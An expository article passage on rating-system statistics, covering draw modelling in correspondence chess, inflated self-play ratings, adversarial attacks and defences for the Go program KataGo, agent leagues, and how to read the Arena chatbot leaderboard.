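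The estimated effect was modest. With β0 at −0.471 and β1 at 0.120, two players rated 1500 draw 23.8% of their games, and two players rated 1847 draw 28.4%. (The paper prints 48.9% for the second figure, which is an arithmetic error.) White's share of decisive games barely changed, from 54.5% at the lower rating to 55.4% at the higher one.

These estimates don't extend well to the best players. At 2700, the same formula gives a draw rate of about 42%, but the Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) reports that elite grandmasters draw more than 70% of their games. The US Open and elite tournaments have different pools of players, but a gap this large suggests that draws increase faster near the top. Glickman acknowledges that a straight-line dependence on strength may be too simple and suggests a flexible curve instead.

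### Why correspondence chess changed its ratings

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) had more reason than most to try modelling draws, because about 95% of games between its top players are draws. Until 2023 it used an Elo system with a scale of 640 points instead of 400 and a K of 10 for players rated 2400 or higher.

That formula greatly overestimated how well the favourites would do. Gray (2021), in *Congress proposal 2021-031 Alteration to Appendix 1*, compared the formula's predictions with games from 2015 to 2018 in which at least one player was rated above 2450. The table shows the favourites' net wins (wins minus losses).

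| Rating difference | Games | Predicted net wins | Actual net wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 4,362 | 157 | 56 |
| About 60 | 2,780 | 299 | 90 |
| About 100 | 1,585 | 282 | 94 |
| About 200 | 396 | 137 | 97 |

Favourites rated about 100 points above their opponents should have scored 58.9% but scored 53.0%. They therefore tended to lose rating points even when they played as well as such players normally do. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of players rated above 2600 fell from 80 to 20. One delegate, Per Söderberg, complained during the debate that his rating fell with each draw against a lower-rated player.

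Gray, Australia's delegate, proposed doubling the scale to 1,280 points for games between players rated above 2400, and doubling their K to 20. The predicted score at a 100-point difference would have dropped to 54.5%, much closer to the actual score. The favourite would still have lost about 0.9 points for a draw, because the larger K would have offset the smaller gap between the predicted score and the draw, but wins would have counted for about twice as much.

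Austin Lockwood, the federation's services director, agreed with much of Gray's analysis of the problem but asked Glickman to review the proposed formula. According to Lockwood, the review found that the formula made slightly but not significantly better predictions for elite players and worse ones for ordinary players. In *Congress proposal 2021-033 Develop a Bespoke Rating System for ICCF*, Lockwood (2021) instead asked for up to €13,000 to develop a new system with expert help. His team had built software that could apply any rating formula to more than half a million past games, so they could compare formulas without experimenting on players' real ratings.

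The federation had previously considered replacing Elo with Glicko, an earlier system by Glickman. In a review, it tested Glicko on its own games but rejected it to avoid volatile ratings (ICCF, 2018). Glicko gives each player a rating and a rating deviation (RD), a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the rating is. Ratings with a high RD change more after a game, and results against opponents with a high RD count for less.

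*Essential elements of a rating system for correspondence chess* (Staroske, Doren and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 882 players, conducted after delegates voted for a new system. Respondents wanted ratings to be adjusted for the high number of draws and not to fluctuate excessively. They thought letting both players gain points from a draw would be harmful. These preferences matter because a model that predicts results well can still change ratings in ways players dislike.

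### The best fit and the version officials chose

Glickman combined the new draw model with Glicko and fitted it to 392,658 federation games by 8,976 players. The best fit implied that equal players draw 41.6% of their games at a rating of 1500 and 95% at 2500. These rates correspond to ν values of about 1.4 and 38 in Davidson's model.

ICCF officials rejected this version, partly because many strong players would have ended up with ratings above 3000. When nearly every game is a draw, the model gives a large rating gap for even a small lead in score. If two players' ratings average 2500 and one scores 53% against the other, the gap is 21 points on the standard Elo scale but about 360 in the best-fitting version. The federation wanted new ratings and titles to remain comparable with old ones, although high numbers are not a statistical fault, since a rating scale can have any spread. The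 officials also objected that draws between top players would hardly change their ratings.

The adopted version assumes that equal players draw 60% of their games at 1500 and 80% at 2500, so ν rises only from 3 to 8. When two players' ratings average 2500, a 53% score then corresponds to a gap of about 104 points. This is close to the gap under the old ratings, where favourites rated about 100 points higher had scored 53.0%.

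ICCF (2025) acknowledges that top players draw more than 80% of their games, but gives two reasons for assuming a lower probability in its current system: some highly rated players may draw less often, and a lower probability can make rating changes depend more on the opponent's rating. It calls the assumed probability "slightly lower", which understates the difference, because an 80% draw rate leaves four times as many decisive games as a 95% rate. The adopted version is therefore a compromise for updating ratings and shouldn't be used to forecast how often top players will draw.

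ICCF (2022) changed its rules for the new system from December 2022 and began using it in 2023. Lockwood told the Harvard Gazette that the system seemed to be performing well and had drawn few complaints. That is evidence that players accept it, but a fair test of its accuracy would compare its predictions with results since 2023.

### How far one draw moves two ratings

Suppose a player rated 2600 draws with one rated 2500. Under standard Elo with a K of 10, the favourite's expected score is 0.640, so the draw moves 1.4 points from the favourite to the opponent. On the federation's old 640-point scale, the expected score is 0.589 and the change is 0.9 points.

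In the adopted version, ν is 8.4 at an average rating of 2550. The favourite has a 12.7% chance of winning, an 80.1% chance of drawing and a 7.2% chance of losing, for an expected score of 0.528. With the best-fitting parameters, the chances are 2.8%, 95.6% and 1.6%, and the expected score is 0.506, close to the 0.5 scored for a draw.

The size of the change also depends on each player's RD. The table uses an RD of 100 for both players, and its last two rows use the federation's published update formulas, which also account for uncertainty about the opponent's strength.

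| System | Favourite's expected score | Change for 2600 player | Change for 2500 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Elo, K = 10 | 0.640 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Federation's old Elo, K = 10 | 0.589 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Best-fitting version | 0.506 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Adopted version | 0.528 | −1.6 | +1.5 |

The adopted version's prediction was closer to the result than the old system's, but it takes more points from the favourite because an RD of 100 allows a game to move the rating about as far as a K of 57 would. If both players had an RD of 50, the favourite would lose only 0.4 points in the adopted version and 0.1 in the best-fitting one. At either RD, a draw moves the ratings about four times as far in the adopted version as in the best-fitting one, which is what officials wanted.

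Decisive games change ratings far more than draws do in both versions. If the 2500 player won and both players had an RD of 100, the winner would gain about 29 points. That is as much as they would gain from 19 draws against the same opponent in the adopted version and about 90 in the best-fitting one. Under standard Elo, a win adds less than five such draws would. An established player's rating can therefore depend heavily on a few wins and losses, including any caused by illness or clerical errors.

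### When a draw counts as evidence of strength

Glickman's model predicts draws and, if strong players draw more often, also treats a player's draws as evidence of strength. At the maximum-likelihood solution, a player's actual points equal the expected points, but a draw counts as (1 + β1)/2 points in both totals instead of 1/2. With the best-fitting correspondence parameters, a draw counts as about 0.79 points. In the model of rare mistakes, it counts as 1, because a draw shows as well as a win does that a player didn't make a losing mistake.

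Modelling draws can produce large rating differences between players with the same score. Under Elo, 10 wins and 90 draws give the same 35-point lead as 55 wins and 45 losses. If two players have these records against opponents whose strength is known to be exactly 2000, maximum likelihood with the best-fitting parameters puts the player with 90 draws 374 points above the opponents and the other player 290 points below them.

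The first rating may be reasonable for a player who never lost. The second is a poor guide to results, because the player beat those opponents 55–45. The model treats the lack of draws as a sign of weakness and gives it more weight than the winning score. An adventurous player could easily have such a record, so the designers of a system that uses draws in this way need to check whether players of equal strength draw equally often.

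The federation's update formulas avoid the problem by always counting a draw as half a point. They use the draw probabilities to calculate the expected score, but a draw between equals leaves both ratings almost unchanged. If the formulas used the model's exact value for a draw, two players rated 2500 with an RD of 100 would each gain about a point, which is what the surveyed players had opposed. Ratings at the top would also inflate, because players who draw 95% of their games would be pulled toward about 4,090, the rating at which the adopted parameters imply that many draws. The half-point rule keeps ratings stable but ignores most of the information that a player's draw rate might provide.

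With the exact values and fixed parameters, draw rates could even be used to compare players who never meet. If the players within each of two groups were evenly matched, and one group drew 41.6% of its games and the other 95%, the best-fitting version would put the groups 1,000 points apart without any games between them. The Bradley–Terry model can't compare separate pools, so this would be an advance if the assumed link between strength and drawing held in both groups.

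The link between draw rate and strength often won't hold. A model that relies on it would rate two beginners as experts if they agreed to a draw in every game. Engine testers can halve the draw rate by changing the openings, and the model would then rate the engines as weaker. In correspondence chess, a high draw rate may show only that both players use good engines. Even a link that fits past games well may change as engines improve, so officials would have to keep re-estimating it. Near optimal play, the model also relies on parameters estimated mostly from weaker players' games.

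A draw model also does little to separate two closely matched players, because only decisive games can put one ahead of the other. Tani reported only draws so far in the 34th world championship final. If the remaining games are also drawn, swapping any two players' names would leave the table of results unchanged. Any model that uses only those results must then give all the finalists the same strength, and any gaps in their published ratings will come from earlier games.

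## Checking self-play ratings against outside opponents

A rating reflects a competitor's mistakes only if opponents in the pool can expose them. This is a particular problem for programs trained by self-play, which learn from games between versions of the same program. Developers often rate these programs by having new versions play old ones. Such a rating can keep climbing without the program getting close to optimal play.

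### How a self-play rating grows

Suppose version 2 of a program scores 64% against version 1, version 3 scores 64% against version 2, and so on. Each step adds 100 Elo points, so version 21 is rated 2,000 points above version 1, although the two may never have played each other.

Random errors in such a chain grow slowly. With 400 games per step and no draws, the standard error is about 18 points for each gap and about 81 points for the sum of 20 gaps. Errors that are always in the same direction add up in full. If 20 points of each 100-point gap come from tricks that work only against the previous version, the total is 400 points too high. Keeping only the versions that pass a test adds a similar bias, because those versions were, on average, a little lucky in the test.

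Rock, paper, scissors is the extreme case. Suppose a program that nearly always plays rock repeatedly retrains to beat its latest version. It switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. If each version beats the previous one 99% of the time, each round of training adds 798 points to the chained rating. After 30 rounds, the rating has risen by almost 24,000 points, but the program is playing rock again.

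Having every version play every other would reveal the circle and give them all nearly the same rating, but it wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share.

### AlphaGo Zero's rating in 2017

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, is the best-known program with a very high self-play rating. Google DeepMind (2017) published a chart comparing it with earlier versions of AlphaGo and with Crazy Stone, an unrelated program. The approximate ratings below come from that chart, and the exact ones from a research summary, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The Elo formula gives the last column.

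| Program | Rating | Implied chance of beating AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 1,900 | 1 in 160 million |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 1 in 127,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1 in 4,100 |
| AlphaGo Master | about 4,800 | 1 in 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 | |

Only the gap to Master is small enough to measure in a match of ordinary length. Estimates of the larger gaps depend on results against programs in between, most of which were related to AlphaGo Zero. An early version of AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against AlphaGo Lee, so the improvement was certainly large. But a 100–0 score has at least a 5% chance at any lead above about 600 points, so it can't confirm a lead of 1,446.

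The comparison with human players is just as hard to check. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) put AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. A gap of 1,500 points implies that they would win about one game in 5,600.

AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, had better reference points in two of its three games. Silver (2018) compared its chess rating with Stockfish's and its shogi rating with Elmo's, both champion programs. In Go, AlphaZero was again compared with AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

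These curves also aren't anchored to perfect play, unlike those in the Hex experiments, where a perfect player's rating was set to zero. A self-play curve may level off because the program is near its maximum strength, or only because it has stopped finding new ways to beat other versions of itself.

### When the rating predicts the wrong winner

Balduzzi and colleagues examined results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an outside program, Zen. One version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The table compares their results with the predictions of ordinary Elo ratings and of an extended model that adds two numbers per player.

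| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The value version beat the policy version in 70% of their games, which corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points. But it lost most of its games to Zen, which the policy version beat every time. A developer who tested only against other versions of the same program would have missed this and kept the value version. The Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

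Balduzzi and colleagues separate results like these into a transitive part, which ratings can represent, and a cyclic part, which they can't. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each pair's win rate into an Elo gap.
2. Give each competitor a rating equal to its average gap against the whole pool, counting the gap to itself as zero. The differences between these ratings are the transitive part.
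3. Subtract those differences from the actual gaps. The remainder is the cyclic part.

We can apply this to the three Go programs by counting the 100% result as 99%, since a perfect score has no finite rating gap. The value version then leads the policy version by 147 points, the policy version leads Zen by 798, and Zen leads the value version by 70. The average gaps are 217 for the policy version, 26 for the value version and −243 for Zen.

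These ratings put the value version 268 points ahead of Zen, but the match results put it 70 behind. The error is 339 points, and it is the same in the other two pairings. A quick way to find the error is to add the three observed gaps around the circle and divide by three. The sum would be zero if ratings could explain the results, but it is 1,016, which gives an error of 339.

The extended model picked the right winner in all three pairings. Part of its advantage comes from having more parameters per player, which let it fit the results it was built from at least as well as a simpler version would. A fairer test would be to predict games that weren't used to fit it.

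### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Ratings also depend on how many similar opponents are in the pool. Suppose that rock, paper and scissors each beat one rival 99% of the time, and a second paper player joins. A Bradley–Terry fit now puts scissors about 180 points above rock, even though rock beats scissors 99% of the time. The gap comes only from the extra paper player, which scissors usually beats and rock usually loses to. Similarly, ratings from a pool made up mostly of one program's versions favor players that do well against that program.

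Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which is based on an imaginary game. Two people each choose a competitor, or a random mixture of competitors, and each person's payoff is the log-odds that their choice beats the other's. At equilibrium, neither person can do better by choosing differently. Each competitor's score is its average log-odds of winning against the equilibrium mixture.

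In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium gives each player a weight of one-third. When a second paper player joins, the two share paper's third and everyone still scores zero. If one competitor beats every other more than half the time, it gets all the weight, and everyone else's score depends only on how they do against it.

Nash averaging removes the effect of copies, but a small change in the results can turn a three-way tie into a clear win for one competitor. The method also can't give weight to an opponent that isn't in the pool, so if every version of a program has the same blind spot, the equilibrium among them has it too.

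### The spinning top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in most games people enjoy, circular results become rare as players improve. If so, they matter less near the ceiling. The paper describes strategies as forming a spinning top, with height representing overall strength and width representing the number of circular results at that strength. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles beat one another. It narrows toward the best strategies, and also toward the worst, because few strategies lose to everything.

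"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous circle of strategies at middling skill levels, each beating the next. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to any table of results they like. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling before the result is settled, so it contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play these strategies seriously, and the proof doesn't establish that circles disappear among the strongest strategies.

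The evidence for narrowing comes from experiments on nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players from two standard search methods, varying how far they searched and their random choices, and including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture for the whole set, removed the players in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players until none were left. A large cluster means that many players balance one another. Clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller among weaker and stronger players. Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, did not fit this pattern because its clusters kept growing with strength.

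*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). Circles of three were most common among players who won 40% to 60% of their games. This is weaker evidence because a simple count of circles would also peak wherever most of the players are.

The hypothesis has to be true in one sense for perfect players. Nobody beats a perfect player over a game pair, so a perfect player can't be part of a circle in which each player beats the next. The practical question is how close to perfect a program must be before it can't be part of one either. The experiments can't answer that for the strongest programs, because the players came from ordinary search methods and nobody had trained them to beat a particular opponent.

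### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its replies, but couldn't see the network's weights.

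The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo with its search turned off, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. This attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape. It is called the ring attack here to avoid confusion with circular results.

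KataGo's strength depends on its visits, the number of search steps it takes per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans. The ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the uncorrected version at that setting. It still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

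In the direct match at 4,096 visits, the attacker's lead over KataGo is equivalent to 623 Elo points, but the attacker plays Go badly. According to the project's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat it convincingly. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

People can also carry out the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a professional to beat anyone.

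Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence against the claim that skilled play is mostly transitive. In the strictest version of the spinning top model, strategies form layers, and each strategy beats everything in the layers below it. KataGo, the attacker and an amateur would all have to share a layer, which would put KataGo far from the top. In the looser version, only whole clusters have to beat the clusters below, so a strong program can still lose to a particular weak one. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that training algorithms might find such opponents. Under either version, KataGo's rating did not reveal the vulnerability.

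### Defences against the attacks

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

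The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 96% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
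| Same, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

None of the defences stopped every new attack, but some made attacks harder. The separate attacker in the second-to-last row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took few resources and worked well, so a test that reused old attacks would have greatly overstated how robust the defences were.

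The transformer is a different type of network but learned the same weakness, so the network's design is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side can evaluate well.

### Why a high rating doesn't limit exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly a competitor can do against the opponent best suited to beat it. For game pairs, where two perfect players average half a point per game,

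exploitability = 1/2 − expected score against the best possible opponent

A perfect player has an exploitability of zero, and a player that some opponent always beats has the maximum of 0.5. KataGo scored 2.7% against the ring attacker at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.473. That score is far below the 25% that Regan's "top-class" standard requires.

A rating is based on average results, so a program with a high rating can still lose badly to a particular opponent. Suppose a program scores 90% against each of 99 equally strong opponents but only 3% against a hundredth. Its average score is still 89.1%. If all 100 opponents had the same rating, its rating lead over them would fall from 382 points to 366. If the hundredth opponent never joins the pool, the rating doesn't change.

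Conversely, the random optimal chess player in the earlier example has an exploitability of zero but is rated only 7 points above grandmasters.

An attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might succeed where it failed. Calculating exploitability exactly is possible only in fairly small games. Wang and colleagues also note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so we can't assume that chess engines are as vulnerable as KataGo.

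Nash averaging would give KataGo, the ring attacker and an amateur the same score, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. Equal scores make sense to someone worried about being exploited, but they are a poor guide for choosing a program to analyse ordinary games.

### Alpha-Kitten and the best agent in a league

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) directly compares results inside and outside a self-play pool. Its agents are programs trained to play the two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens, in which players can't see each other's cards and luck matters a lot. They came from ten training runs using five recipes, which differed in the teachers the agents first copied and the opponents they then practised against. The best 50 agents played a tournament with 500 games per pair, and the top 20 played another with 2,000 games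 per pair.

Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by Bradley–Terry ratings and also by match record, which counts how many opponents an agent beat in more than half of their games. The two rankings often disagreed, as they did for these two agents:

| Agent | Tournament | Games won | Matches won–lost | Bradley–Terry rank | Match-record rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50 agents | 58.5% | 38–11 | 1 | 8 |
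| Generalist | 50 agents | 57.0% | 47–2 | 2 | 1 |
| Specialist | 20 agents | 53.9% | 8–11 | 2 | 9 |
| Generalist | 20 agents | 54.5% | 19–0 | 1 | 1 |

In the larger tournament, the specialist won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. It got a high rating because it beat some agents by large margins, although it lost to more than half of the opponents in the second tournament. Both rankings are valid, because the Bradley–Terry rating depends on the margin of each win, while the match record counts only who won.

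Among the top 20 agents in the larger tournament, 15% of trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Some of these cycles must be due to luck, since coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of trios. In 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin. These upsets are better evidence of real cycles, because chance would produce fewer than five of them if the higher-rated agent were always at least as good.

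Practice against varied opponents improved agents' results outside the league but worsened them inside it. Two of the recipes differed only in a setting that gave one recipe's agents more games against fixed opponents and fewer against their own past versions. Those agents won 92.7% of their games against two large language models, compared with 85.2% for the other recipe's agents, a difference of about 137 Elo points. But in the 20-agent tournament, their average rank by match record was worse, at 17.7th compared with 14th.

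Across all 20 agents, the correlation between rank in the league and rank against the language models was −0.12 by match record and −0.28 by Bradley–Terry. With so few agents, neither is clearly different from zero. All 20 had qualified by their ratings, so a wider range of agents might show a positive link. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe with only one random seed, so the effect of the training setting needs to be replicated. The agents also did better against a random player and a rule-based bot, but both were among the fixed opponents in training, so only the language models were new opponents.

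### How to check a self-play rating

The first step is to find outside opponents whose training has as little as possible in common with the program's. Picking programs from different developers isn't enough. People have beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt with the ring attack, and although separate teams built these programs, they probably learned in much the same way as KataGo. A good set of opponents might include a program with hand-written rules, one that relies mainly on search, and a strong human.

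Testers can have both the old and the new version play each outside opponent, then compare the rating gain in those games with the gain in self-play. Measuring a 100-point improvement to within about 50 points takes roughly 390 games per version against an evenly matched outsider, assuming no draws. If the new version gained 100 points against its predecessor but nothing against outsiders, it has probably learned only to beat closely related versions.

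When the outside opponents are much weaker, a handicap can make the games informative again. In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*) with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points of territory (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time. Three games are far too few for a precise estimate, since the result is compatible with KataGo winning anywhere from 1% to 91% of such games. A longer series would measure the gap in stones, without relying on a chain of comparisons between earlier versions.

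A few opponents should stay in the pool permanently, with their settings unchanged, to anchor later ratings. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three simple programs as reference points for the scores of 12 language-model systems across ten board games. A random player finished ahead of 0.8% of its opponents, a rule-based player 10.0%, and a search program 44.6%, a higher score than five of the 12 systems. The search program's score ranged from 0% in one game to 83% in another, so several anchors are safer than one.

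The next test is to train an opponent specifically to beat the finished program. The report should give the opponent's win rate, the computing power used to train it and the program's search settings, because the win rate against KataGo depended on the other two. Each fix to the program should be tested against a newly trained opponent. If none succeeds, the program has resisted opponents trained with up to that much computing power, but one trained with more might still beat it.

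Finally, the tester can check for cycles by adding up the three head-to-head Elo gaps around every trio. With 500 games per pair, evenly matched players and no draws, the sum has a standard error of about 27 points, so a total more than 54 points from zero is worth checking. A pool of 20 has 1,140 trios, and about 57 of them would exceed that threshold by chance, so the tester should replay the suspicious ones with fresh games. If the cycles persist, the tester should publish the full table of head-to-head results alongside the ratings. Ananda Kumar recommends reporting a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents, and stating which of them supports any claim about the best agent.

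## Reading chatbot leaderboards when the judges set the limit

Voters decide which model wins on Arena, the best-known chatbot leaderboard, whereas the rules decide the winner in chess and Go. An improvement that voters can't see therefore doesn't raise a model's rating. The site began as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

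A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. As Tang and colleagues describe it, a tie counts as a win and a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. The site's early code, which a user quoted in the discussion *Human level representation?*, treated a vote of "both bad" the same way, so two bad answers affected the ratings just as two equally good ones did.

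The model can also include influences other than quality. For example,

log-odds that voters prefer A = (A's strength − B's strength) + β × (difference in style)

Here β measures how much style sways voters, and the program estimates it together with the strengths. If people tend to choose longer answers whichever model wrote them, that tendency shows up in β rather than in the strengths. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, introduced this adjustment for answer length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

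Arena now corrects two other biases in the same way, both found in a type of vote it began counting in May 2026. These votes come from ordinary chats that Arena turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if they came from the same company as the earlier replies. These comparisons have no tied votes, because Arena discards a comparison when the user skips the vote.

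LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published version of the ranking code, calculates a 95% margin of error for each score. The margin is approximately 680 divided by the square root of the model's number of votes. For example, a model with 4,262 votes has a margin of about 10 points.

### The top of the text leaderboard

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes. The scores, margins and vote counts below come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the rankings. The last column follows from the Elo formula.

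| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Expected score against tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | 53.7% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 52.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 51.7% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 51.4% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 50.7% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 50.4% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 50.3% |
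| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 50.3% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 50.3% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 50.0% |

The margin of error on the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the top two, that is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so the 7-point lead could easily be luck. The leader's 26-point advantage over tenth place is too large to be luck, but the leader would still score only about 54% against that model.

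The scores were even closer in early September. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed the top three models at 1507 ±5, 1505 ±4 and 1504 ±11, and tenth place at 1492 ±5. The leader's expected score against tenth place was about 52%. Claude Fable 5 led that list but was 23 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon by November, so voters could still see some improvement in the newest models.

Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, the range of places it could hold given the margins of error in all the ratings. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst as one plus the number of models whose upper limit is above the given model's lower limit. Gemini 4 Neon ranked third, but its spread runs from first place to at least tenth.

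Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a very cautious rule. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both of their rank spreads include third place. But Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 12, which is good evidence that voters prefer it.

### Why the scores are so close

A 7-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51%. That could happen in at least three ways:

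- **The models are nearly equal.** A gives the better answer on 51% of prompts and B on 49%, and voters always see which is better.
- **Most prompts are too easy.** Both models answer 90% of prompts equally well. On the other 10%, A is better six times out of ten.
- **Voters can't see the difference.** A is better on 60% of all prompts, but voters recognise the better answer only a tenth of the time.

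These explanations predict different results if the leaderboard uses harder prompts or better judges.

| Explanation | Gap in ordinary votes | Gap on hard prompts only | Gap with judges who see every difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal models | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Easy prompts | 7 | 70 | 7 |
| Voters who can't see the difference | 7 | 7 or less | 70 |

Hard prompts might even reduce the gap in the last row, because people may be worse at judging answers to difficult questions.

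Arena's web-development leaderboard, where voters compare working web pages, suggests that the top models are not equally good at everything. In the same week, its top ten ranged from 1824 to 1743, which gives first place an expected score of 61% against tenth. Claude Fable 5.2 came first there but seventh for text, and OpenAI had four models in the web-development top ten but none in the text top ten. The models clearly differ at building websites, but those differences may not matter in ordinary conversation, so text voters aren't necessarily missing something.

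Voters with opposite tastes can also produce close scores. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. For 72% of the votes that picked a winner, someone else had made the opposite choice between the same two models. When they ranked the models separately for each language, the score gaps were far larger, and the order changed. Grok 4 was in the overall top five but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

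The 72% figure is less striking than it seems. If one model beats another 64 to 36, 36 votes on each side cancel out, which is already 72%. The differences between languages are better evidence, although some of the groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. In groups that small, many models are undefeated or winless, which makes the fitted gaps enormous. Moondra and colleagues also note that on May 4, 2026, only 50 points separated the top 50 models. That gives first place an expected score of 57% against fiftieth. (The paper has 53%, apparently from using e instead of 10 in the formula.)

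### What a tied vote means

Tang and colleagues studied ties in three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search tools and 30,000 on models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. They went through each set in chronological order, used the current ratings to predict whether the next vote would be a win, a loss or a tie, and then updated the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each vote.

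They then repeated the test but left the ratings unchanged after a tie. The predictions got slightly better in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and data set, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a rating system designed for video games, to 3.0% for Elo. With Elo ratings of search tools, for instance, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

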